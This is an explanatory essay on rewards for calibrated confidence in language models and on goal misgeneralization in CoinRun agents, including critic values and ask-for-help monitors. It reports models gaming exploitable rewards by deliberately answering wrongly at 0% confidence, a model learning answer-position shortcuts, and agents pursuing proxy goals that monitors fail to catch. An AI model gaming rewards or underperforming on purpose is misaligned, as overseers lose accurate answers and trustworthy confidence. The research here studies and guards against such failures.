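| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

In general, the average reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

With honest confidence, the last term disappears and the average reward is *p*². This gives both parts of the theorem behind RLCR. For any answer, the best confidence is its true chance of being right. Among answers with honest confidence, the best is the one most likely to be right, because *p*² rises with *p*. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and deliberate nonsense at 0% confidence earns nothing.

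The proof also covers other scoring rules. When confidence is honest, the average reward rises with *p* at a rate equal to the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one at that confidence. For RLCR this difference is 2*q*, which is never negative, so an answer that is more likely to be right never gets a lower average reward.

The gap is small at low confidence, though. Raising the chance of a right answer from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the average reward, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. With the 1-or-0 reward, each improvement adds 0.10. RLCR therefore rewards a model less for improving on questions it nearly always gets wrong, which could matter for training on very hard problems.

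### What RLCR achieved on familiar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both key paragraphs in a third of cases, only one in another third, and neither in the rest, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers generated 32 responses to each question, and the training algorithm made those with above-average reward more likely. They also trained a model on 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers.

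The table compares RLCR with ordinary 1-or-0 training on new questions of the same kinds. The maths figures are averages over three test sets.

| Questions and reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 1 or 0 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Maths, 1 or 0 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Maths, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

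RLCR greatly improves calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, but it improves discrimination less. A model that reported the average success rate, 62%, as its confidence on every HotpotQA question would have a Brier score of about 0.24, only modestly worse than RLCR's 0.21.

On HotpotQA, RLCR slightly outperformed a separately trained grader of the same size, and it needs only one model. On maths, it had the same ECE as the grader but a lower AUROC (0.67 against 0.78). The model's analyses of its maths solutions were generic and rarely referred to particular steps. When the team trained the model on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, before applying RLCR, the AUROC rose to 0.78 and the ECE fell to 0.08.

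The reward contributed more to calibration than the written analysis did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. The ordinary model's ECE was still 0.34 when they asked it for an analysis.

The gain also depends on the starting model. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR reduced the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09. With the newer Qwen3-8B it got only from 0.36 to 0.23, and the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58. The theorem describes the best possible policy under the reward, and training need not reach it. (How RLCR performs outside its training domain is a separate matter.)

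### Why the logarithmic score fails here

Since the logarithmic score is proper as well, it might seem a natural substitute for the squared error. The reward would be 1 + ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. Honest confidence is still the best report for any given answer, but the best answer is no longer always the one most likely to be right. The average reward with honest confidence is

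*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

| Chance of being right | RLCR | 1 or 0 plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

An answer that is sure to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. An honest attempt earns less than that on average unless its chance of being right is above about 65%. On harder questions, the model therefore does best by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence. This happens because the calibration penalty has no limit, so a correct answer given with very low confidence loses far more than the one point it earns for being correct.

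Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with a guessing game. Each draw picked one of five options according to hidden probabilities, and the model saw up to five past draws before predicting the next one. The prompt also allowed it to output −1, which is never right, with confidence 0. Under the logarithmic version, the model soon output −1 almost every time. Its accuracy was zero, but its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0.00. The RLCR model kept predicting draws, with 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02.

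On HotpotQA, the same logarithmic reward did not cause this failure. Accuracy was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07, both slightly worse than RLCR's. In the guessing game, by contrast, the prompt had pointed out the loophole, and the model was unsure far more often. The team suspected that the data and model size determine whether the failure appears.

### Keeping the answer out of the reward's reach

Another way to stop a model from sabotaging its answers is to train only the confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) describes confidence as a bet, in which high confidence earns a large reward if the answer is right and a large penalty if it is wrong. The reward is the logarithmic score, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with no extra point for correctness.

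If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, its average reward before rescaling is −0.61 when the model reports 70% confidence, −0.69 at 50% and −0.76 at 90%. The model writes its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The researchers treat 0 as slightly above 0% and 10 as slightly below 100%, because the reward uses a logarithm and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

If this reward applied to the whole response, the system's best strategy would be to give a worthless answer with 0% confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid that by generating the answer first and then keeping it fixed, so training adjusts only the confidence that follows. They used Llama 3 8B and trivia questions. Without this training, the model's written confidence had an ECE of 0.35, and they report that the betting reward improved calibration substantially.

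The same group used the betting reward in a diagnostic system, described in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025). One language model plays two roles. The first names the most likely of four abdominal diseases and states a confidence from 0 to 10. The second reads both and either orders another test or gives a diagnosis. Supervised learning trains the choice of disease, and the betting reward trains the stated confidence.

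Damani and colleagues tested the effect of the restriction, using the squared error as the only reward and starting from a model already trained for accuracy. When they applied the reward to the whole response, the model came to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and accuracy fell to zero. When they applied it only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that a model already trained on the 1-or-0 reward may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other.

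*ConfTuner* dispenses with reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have a model answer a question and continue with "Confidence:", and then read off the probability it gives to each number from 0 to 100 as the next word. If *w*ᵢ is the probability of writing *i*, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

Σ *w*ᵢ (*y* − *i*/100)².

Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model writes "90" with probability 0.8 and "40" with probability 0.2. The loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.68. Training shifts probability from "90" towards lower numbers. This loss scores all 101 numbers at once from a single marked answer, whereas reinforcement learning would try one number at a time and learn from the reward for that number.

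The loss is a weighted average of squared errors, so its expected value is lowest when all the weight is on the number with the smallest expected error. Li and colleagues prove that this is the number closest to the true chance that the answer is right. Since the loss treats the answer as given, it creates no incentive to answer badly. As with RLCR, results differed greatly between models. In tests on HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral 8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B.

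### Stating the penalty in advance

Kalai and colleagues, who trace guessing to exams that give no credit for "I don't know", propose a rule that needs no written percentage. The instructions for each question state a threshold *t* and tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

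If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the confidence threshold is *t*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*. At the 75% threshold, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

Several exams for people have used penalties like this, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues argue that the instructions should state the threshold, so that one model can do best at every threshold. If the penalties were hidden, no single model could do this, and developers would disagree about how cautious a model should be. They also want the rule added to the mainstream tests that developers already compete on, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence.

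If a model answers only when its confidence is above 75%, an answer doesn't show whether that confidence is 76% or 99%. Damani and colleagues trained a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and half a point for "I don't know", so declining scores better on average when confidence is below 50%. When they asked the model for its confidence as a percentage, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, only slightly better than the 0.37 of a model rewarded with just 1 or 0 points.

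Combining every threshold into one reward lets the system report a full percentage. Imagine that the same question appears once for each threshold between 0 and 1, and that a system with confidence *q* answers whenever the threshold is below *q*. If every threshold counts equally, the total is *q* points for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. If the threshold *t* instead has weight 2(1 − *t*), the totals are 1 − (1 − *q*)² and −*q*², which is RLCR's reward. RLCR is therefore equivalent to a series of exams with stated penalties, most of them with low thresholds. A deliberately wrong answer can't help in any of these exams, because it never earns more than the 0 points for declining.

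### Which rewards a model can exploit

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026), Tan, Lin and colleagues worked out which rewards encourage bad answers. They consider any pair of formulas, one that sets the reward for a right answer at each confidence level and one that does the same for a wrong answer. A model can exploit the pair if it sometimes earns more by lowering its chance of being right.

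A model can abandon a question only some of the time. Suppose it has an 80% chance of being right, but the reward is higher for having a 40% chance and reporting it honestly. The model can answer properly half the time, write gibberish the other half, and report 40% confidence every time, which is perfectly calibrated.

A reward under which honest confidence is best passes the test if, at confidence close to zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. The same then holds at every higher confidence, because raising confidence increases the reward for a right answer and decreases the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues also prove that every reward that passes this test is equivalent to a weighted series of threshold exams like those above, apart from constants added to the two formulas.

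The table applies the test to the main candidates. The last column gives a threshold for the chance of being right. Below that threshold, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns more reward than an honest attempt.

| Reward | If right | If wrong | Sabotage pays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − *q*)² | −*q*² | Never |
| Equal-weight thresholds | *q* | *q* + ln(1 − *q*) | Never |
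| RLCR with doubled squared error | 1 − 2(1 − *q*)² | −2*q*² | 50% |
| 1 or 0 plus logarithmic score | 1 + ln *q* | ln(1 − *q*) | 65% |
| Squared error alone | −(1 − *q*)² | −*q*² | 100% |
| Logarithmic score alone | ln *q* | ln(1 − *q*) | 100% |

The 1-or-0 reward gives a system no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, but it also gives no incentive to report any particular confidence. The fourth row shows that even the squared error can reward deliberately wrong answers if a developer gives it too much weight relative to correctness. RLCR uses a weight of 1, the largest that avoids this problem.

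To test whether models learn these strategies, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, with each reward on four sets of questions. The two rewards that gave no credit for correctness reduced accuracy to almost zero on all four. The next table shows accuracy for the two subtler exploitable rewards. The modified version of HotpotQA removes two sources at random, so some of its questions lack the relevant information.

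| Questions | 1 or 0 | RLCR | Doubled squared error | 1 or 0 plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| BigMath, hard | 32% | 31% | 32% | 27% |
| HotpotQA | 66% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 63% | 63% | 53% | 20% |
| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 42% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

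The results largely match the theory. The logarithmic reward, which makes sabotage worthwhile on more questions, did more damage than the doubled squared error. On modified HotpotQA, the doubled squared error cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, so the model was giving up more often on hard questions. By the end of training, some responses were just "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

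On ordinary HotpotQA, neither reward caused visible harm, which agrees with the earlier result from MIT. A developer who tested an exploitable reward only there would have missed the problem. Selective sabotage can also be hard to notice elsewhere, because overall accuracy may still rise during training while the model stops trying to answer the hardest questions correctly.

Giving the logarithmic score less weight can make it safe. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19 and set the lowest confidence the model could report at about 0.5%. With those settings, sabotage would increase the reward only at confidences below that minimum. Accuracy stayed close to that of 1-or-0 training on all four sets.

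A reward that passes the test can still train a model poorly. The equal-weight reward can't be exploited, but models trained with it answered only 33% of easy DeepMath questions correctly, compared with 53% for the 1-or-0 reward. One possible reason is that the equal-weight reward increases very little when a model improves slightly on hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from zero to 10% adds 0.005 to the average reward, half of what it adds under RLCR.

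Among rewards that can't be exploited, a developer can also choose whether to penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more. RLCR penalizes both equally. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting either 80% or 40% lowers the average reward by 0.04. Under the equal-weight reward, reporting 80% lowers it by 0.077 and reporting 40% lowers it by 0.038, so this reward would suit a use where overconfidence is the more dangerous mistake.

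In the experiments, rewards that punished overconfidence more tended to produce less confident models. The main exception was Qwen3 4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format. All the models were small, with at most about 4 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find an exploit faster.

### Right according to whom?

All of these rewards rely on a grader to judge answers, so a model learns to report its chance of satisfying that grader. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct, and the grader's only error is to reject one correct answer in ten. The model earns the most by reporting 72%. In training on HotpotQA, the grader accepted only an exact match with the stored answer, so a correct answer in different words counted as an error. For maths, Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers, because mistakes by the automatic checker could destabilise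 training.

Questions that lack the information needed to answer them raise a different problem. A model could write "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or give its best guess with close to 0% confidence. Both may be honest, but a grader that accepts only the stored answer will penalize the first. With such a grader, a model trained on RLCR's reward learns to give the low-confidence guess. Tan and colleagues leave open which response developers should encourage.

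A single answer can also leave out other plausible ones. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. One of the paper's models suggested tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. If only pneumonia were right, the squared errors would be 0.16, 0.49 and 0.09, and the reward would be 1 − 0.74/3, or about 0.75.

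Training a model to list several answers can make its first answer less accurate. On a set of diagnostic cases, the list model's first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained with RLCR to give only one. On modified HotpotQA, where the missing paragraphs often leave several answers plausible, the list model's first answer was right 19% of the time, compared with 17% for the single-answer model. Puri and colleagues found that training on lists also improved the calibration of the stated chance that at least one of the answers is right. A doctor deciding which tests to order may find that number more useful than the confidence in a single guess.

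## Can an agent tell how close it is to its reward?

Robots, game-playing programs and other agents act step by step, and their reward may come only at the end. A proposed confidence output estimates how close the agent is to that reward. If confidence is low, or if the situation is unlike anything in training, the agent stops and waits for help.

A low estimate and an unfamiliar situation are different warnings. A chess program that has lost its queen may be in a familiar position with little chance of winning, while a delivery robot on a street it has never used may be about to succeed.

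### Shutdown in unfamiliar situations

A forum thread, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, discusses the second kind of warning. The original poster asked whether an agent could lose its goal in a new environment but keep its skills, like a soldier who defects to another army and fights just as well. If goals and skills always failed together, an agent in an unfamiliar environment would just act ineffectively, and people would notice. One participant replied that a trained system relies on many abstractions, and nothing guarantees that the ones its goal depends on will hold for as long as the ones its skills depend on.

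Another participant proposed shutting a system down in a controlled way when its inputs fall outside the training distribution. An autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it, would detect when this happens. It learns to rebuild inputs like those in training well, so a large error suggests that the input is unfamiliar. In the participant's example, a factory robot drops a part and opens the emergency exit while trying to retrieve it. The autoencoder can't compress daylight and open sky into the codes it learned for factory scenes, so a simpler controller takes over and stops the robot.

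The objection was that a new situation may still register as familiar. Suppose a new machine with its own AI arrives on the factory floor. The robot has never worked beside such a machine, so its training may not cover the right behaviour, but the machine may look enough like the old ones for the autoencoder to compress the scene well. The autoencoder could also give the scene a code that stands for something else.

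The proposer then suggested a further check in which the robot would predict at every step what its sensors would register next, and a separate program would add up the errors. If the total rose far above its usual level in simulation, the robot would shut down. This might catch the new machine once it moved in an unexpected way. The proposer was not sure how to add up the errors robustly, and the thread includes no experiment.

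### The critic

Many reinforcement-learning agents already estimate their future reward. In an actor-critic method, an actor gives a probability to each possible action, and a critic estimates the reward still to come. The critic's estimate is called the value. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, is an actor-critic method.

The critic learns from the agent's own play, much as a chatbot's confidence output learns from answers marked right or wrong. Training moves each value the critic predicted towards the reward that followed, if any.

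In the video game CoinRun, the agent gets 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. If later rewards counted in full, a value of 7 would mean a 70% chance of getting the coin. Developers usually make later rewards count for less, by multiplying them by a number γ slightly below 1 for each step of delay. The value is then

*V* = 10 × the average of γ^*T*,

where *T* is the number of steps until the agent reaches the coin, and γ^*T* counts as zero if it never does. With γ at 0.99, a certain coin 20 steps away has a value of 8.2, and one 100 steps away has a value of 3.7. The value therefore measures nearness to the reward quite literally, but it mixes distance with doubt. A value of 4 could mean a certain coin 91 steps away or a 40% chance of one immediately. A stop rule with a fixed cut-off would halt the agent at the start of every long level, so a developer would have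 to compare the value with what is normal at that stage.

The critic also helps to train the actor. In the simplest version, the algorithm computes

*r* + γ*V*(next situation) − *V*(current situation)

after each action, where *r* is any reward that has just arrived. If the result is positive, the action turned out better than the critic had estimated, and training makes it more likely. Once training ends, the actor can run without the critic, and nothing forces the two to agree in situations that neither has met.

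### Agents that run past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) used CoinRun to test what an agent learns when two goals coincide in training. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies. The program-generated levels varied greatly in layout, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers trained agents with PPO on these levels and then moved the coin to random places.

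The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Although the reward was correct throughout, the agents showed goal misgeneralization, a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal that only coincided with the reward in training.

To distinguish this from incompetence, the researchers compared the explanation that an agent was pursuing some goal with the explanation that it was following a policy with no goal. In a simple grid world, a path that led reliably to the goal's old location had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed. The probability was 7% for an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved. Skills and goals can therefore fail separately, contrary to the hope in the forum thread.

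Sometimes it isn't clear which behaviour is the mistake. In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although its training data gave no reason to favour either colour or shape.

### What the critic valued

If the critic had learned the value of the coin, its output could have served as a warning when the agent ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested whether it had, using 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin visible and some without. The critic's values were much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference to them at any stage.

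As a confidence output, this critic would have shown no change as the agent passed the coin, then high confidence at the wall. The rule "stop when the estimate is low" would have let the agent miss its reward.

The critic had also learned to value the end wall, while the actor had learned to move right. To compare the two, the researchers made the wall permeable. In a typical run, the critic's value was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. An actor that followed the critic would have stayed there or come back, but the agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

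Any plan to use a critic as a warning needs separate tests of the critic and the actor, because even a critic that had learned the true value of every situation would not guarantee that the actor pursued that value. A drop in the critic's value beyond the permeable wall could have triggered a stop, but the agent would have stopped because the wall was behind it, not because it had missed the coin.

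The forum's idea of adding up prediction errors would work somewhat better here. Suppose the critic gives a value of 9 at a solid wall and no reward comes. With γ at 0.99, each step there has an error of 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 9 = −0.09. After 100 steps the total is −9, which would be easy to notice. But by then the agent has already passed the coin, and in a more dangerous task it might already have done harm.

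### Asking for help

Another possible warning is an agent's uncertainty about which action to take. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a CoinRun agent could use this uncertainty to decide when to ask for help. The agent had trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. A second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, stood in for a human supervisor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the supervisor chose its next action, and then the first agent took over again.

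The researchers tried five measures based on the actor's output, including the highest probability it gave any action (the agent's version of maximum softmax probability) and how evenly it spread probability over the actions. They set the thresholds from training. For example, one threshold was the level that the highest probability fell below on 20% of training steps.

With these thresholds, the agent asked for help about as often in the new levels as it would have in training. The 20% threshold, for example, led to requests on very close to 20% of steps. Moving the coin therefore barely changed how often the agent was unsure.

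Asking for help still beat no help on all five measures, even when the agent asked very rarely. But the agent asked mostly at the far wall, and seldom when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent detects at the wall that the coin is missing. A simpler explanation may be that the agent had little experience of standing at the wall with nothing left to collect, because training levels ended when it touched the coin.

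They also tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to fit observations from training inside the smallest possible sphere. It rates new observations as more unusual the further they fall from the centre. The detector did barely better than the measures of action uncertainty when applied to the raw images. It did clearly better when applied to the agent's internal activity, but its requests showed no relation to the coin.

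The researchers compared all these methods with an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. When the agents asked equally often, random requests did significantly better than requests based on action uncertainty and about as well as those based on the anomaly detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because they are spread over the whole level, so many come before the agent has passed the coin. This suggests that the benefit of asking came largely from the supervisor's skill, since the agent's uncertainty was a poor guide to when it needed help.

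### Does the agent's internal state contain the coin?

To find out how much better the timing could be, the team trained two policies directly on levels with moved coins to choose, at each step, whether the agent or the supervisor should act. The researchers call these policies skylines. They are upper bounds and not practical methods, because a developer normally can't train on the environment where problems will arise.

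One policy received the game's images, and the other received only the first agent's internal activity. Both far outperformed all the earlier methods, and even the supervisor playing alone, but they used different strategies. The policy with the images called the supervisor on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and on 0% when it was absent. The policy with the agent's internal activity called the supervisor on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It tended to call the supervisor near ledges, where the supervisor could choose the best jump. Many coins in these levels lay on ledges, so this worked well without any reference to coins.

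Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. PPO had trained the network to get the reward, which the agent could do by running right and avoiding hazards. If the internal activity does not represent the coin, no threshold or detector applied to that activity can respond to the coin.

The evidence for this is indirect. A policy that can succeed by responding to ledges gains little from extracting a faint signal about the coin, so its strategy doesn't prove that the signal was absent. In the earlier study, the pixels that most affected the critic's value included the coin as well as the wall, which suggests that at least that network responded to the coin in its usual place. Training a probe to locate the coin from the agent's internal activity would be a more direct test.

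### Handing over for the rest of the level

In a follow-up, *Getting by goal misgeneralization with a little help from an expert* (2026), Czempin, Trinh and colleagues changed the setup so that, after a request, the supervisor keeps control until the end of the level. Plaut, who worked on both studies, argues that this suits high-stakes uses, where a person should take over whenever there is substantial uncertainty.

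A late request for help is more useful when the handover is permanent. If the agent asks at the far wall and help lasts for one step, the supervisor can move it one step back towards the coin, but the agent may run right again on its next turn. With a permanent handover, the supervisor can walk the agent all the way back after a single request.

The random baseline also changed, and now decides at the start of each level whether to hand over. Two simple methods did best against it. One hands over when the actor's top probability falls below a threshold, and the other decides at random at every step whether to hand over, much like the baseline in the earlier study. Ensembles and Deep SVDD did no better than the new baseline.

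One kind of random asking beats another because it is more likely to help agents that take longer. If the agent asks with probability *q* at each step, the chance that it has asked by step *t* is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*t*. With *q* at 1%, the chance is 39% after 50 steps and 87% after 200. An agent that reaches the coin quickly usually finishes without help, while one stuck at the wall almost always gets help. The method works like a timer and needs no information about the coin.

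A timer works in CoinRun because reaching the wall does no harm. Plaut acknowledges this and suggests a version of the game in which the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. In that version, a request at the wall would come too late, whether a timer or a low top probability triggered it.

The ensembles probably did poorly because all their networks had learned to run right, so they didn't disagree as they passed the coin. Plaut's explanation for the anomaly detectors is that moving a small yellow object is a subtler change than researchers usually test them on. These results are also a problem for theorems on asking a mentor, such as those in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), because the theorems depend on the agent recognising unfamiliar situations.

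*YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark from the same group, describes how to set the threshold on the top probability. The researchers run the agent 64 times in the training environment, record its confidence at each step, and choose the threshold that gives the best validation results. The procedure is easy to apply to an existing agent. But all the methods in the follow-up had moderate success at best, and their average scores in CoinRun were all between 8 and 10 out of 10, so no method could score much higher than the others.

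### An estimator trained on the same data

The problem behind the critic's failure is the same as for the coffee-making robot that finds a vase in its way, though the failure itself could be a quirk of one game. The rules "the coin gives 10 points" and "the wall gives 10 points" both correctly predict every reward in training, and a million more levels of the same kind would not change that.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not outside it. An estimator of the reward has the same ambiguity as the agent because it learns from the same record. Which rule it learns depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect the learned rule to use simpler features or give more frequent feedback than the true reward does.

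Even so, a system might be able to detect when the two rules make different predictions. Suppose an estimator kept both. At a coin in the middle of a level, one rule would predict 10 points and the other none. Because this disagreement never occurred in training, it could serve as a warning. An ordinary critic outputs a single value, which would not reveal the disagreement.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) suggest a general version of this in *Goal Misgeneralization*. A system would represent all the functions that perform well on the training data, and defer to people when those functions disagree. This takes a lot of computation, and designers must choose how much disagreement to tolerate. If the system acts only when every function agrees, it may hardly ever act, because almost any action will conflict with at least one of them. If it weights the functions by how plausible they were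 before training, the result can depend heavily on those weights.

Learning from the same data doesn't always produce the same mistake, either. In CoinRun, the actor and the critic learned different proxies for the coin, and in principle a monitor could have compared their outputs. It would have detected a conflict at the permeable wall but not at the coin, since neither output responded to the coin.

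### More varied training

The most direct remedy is to include training levels that separate the two goals. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it far more often in the new environment, and more random levels helped further. Shah and colleagues also found that more varied training prevented the failure in CoinRun. These experiments measured what the agents did. The same levels should also correct the critic, because they contain rewards that can't be predicted from the wall, but this needs to be tested separately.

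A little variation in training isn't always enough. In a maze game where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues first put the cheese in the upper right corner of every training maze, then let it appear anywhere in a region around that corner. Agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted the reward perfectly.

Developers can also make better use of rare levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training methods that choose levels adaptively. Regret is the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score. If an agent always heads for the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when it isn't, so choosing high-regret levels makes the informative ones more common in training. In one set of experiments, the researchers trained agents with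 the cheese only in a limited region around a corner, then tested them with cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with ordinary random sampling scored low for every size of region. The adaptive methods raised the share of informative levels and in some cases reduced the failure.

All of this requires developers to include informative levels, and they can easily overlook what stayed fixed in training. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks up apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. It learned in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, which put it in a situation it had rarely seen in training, and it went on collecting shields it no longer needed. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem.

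Outside games, there is no obvious limit to the conditions that might stay fixed during training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. The goals "book restaurants" and "arrange what the user prefers" led to the same bookings until the pandemic began, and few developers would have thought to include a pandemic in the training.

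### Richer representations

An agent can't respond to the coin's new position if its network has discarded information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues therefore recommend improving the agent's internal representation of its environment. Their image-based policy timed its requests well, so the pixels contained enough information to do this.

Information alone doesn't solve the problem, though. The anomaly detector also received the pixels, and it did barely better than action uncertainty. The coin takes up few pixels, and backgrounds, ground colours and monsters vary much more. A detector needs some way to determine which differences matter, and the training data didn't specify that.

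An agent can even observe that its reward is falling and keep behaving the same way. Shah and colleagues describe this failure in an environment that nobody had designed to produce it. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, another player often visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced that player with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent's past reward was among its inputs, so it had direct evidence of its mistakes. It still followed the new player, collected more and more penalties, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

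A more capable system might do better. A commenter on *Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly doing what a human wants*, a forum post about CoinRun, argues that any AI able to do scientific research would notice that "get the coin" and "reach the far right" both fit its evidence. The AI would give them roughly equal odds, then run an experiment or ask a person. On this view, systems that fail like the CoinRun agent are too limited to be very dangerous.

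The argument assumes that the system treats its own goal as an open question. A system can know enough to distinguish two goals and still pursue the wrong one. In Shah and colleagues' example, the assistant might know that its user prefers video calls and keep booking restaurants. Language models, which know far more than a game agent, can also learn such shortcuts. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always "A", and the model learned to choose by position. Plaut proposes building uncertainty about the goal into training, so that an agent has a reason to ask about its objective when it is unsure.

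### Learning from the new environment

Another approach lets the agent explore the new environment without telling it the reward there. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) did this in *CoinRun* with a method called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). They first trained an agent in the usual way, on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving rewards. It mostly moved right, and it saved images from the first 50 steps of each level.

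ACE compared the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two candidate reward functions that both fitted the training data. One gave high scores for reaching the right-hand end, and the other for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two. For a second agent, a person looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the correct function, which supplied one bit of information. This agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new environment with that function as its reward.

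The table shows how often each agent got the coin in levels where the coin was placed at random. The simplest agent chose at random between moving right and jumping right.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Moves right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard training | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

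An agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway, so the last column is the more informative one. The standard agent's small gain probably came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. (The scores aren't comparable with those in the other CoinRun studies, which counted successes differently.)

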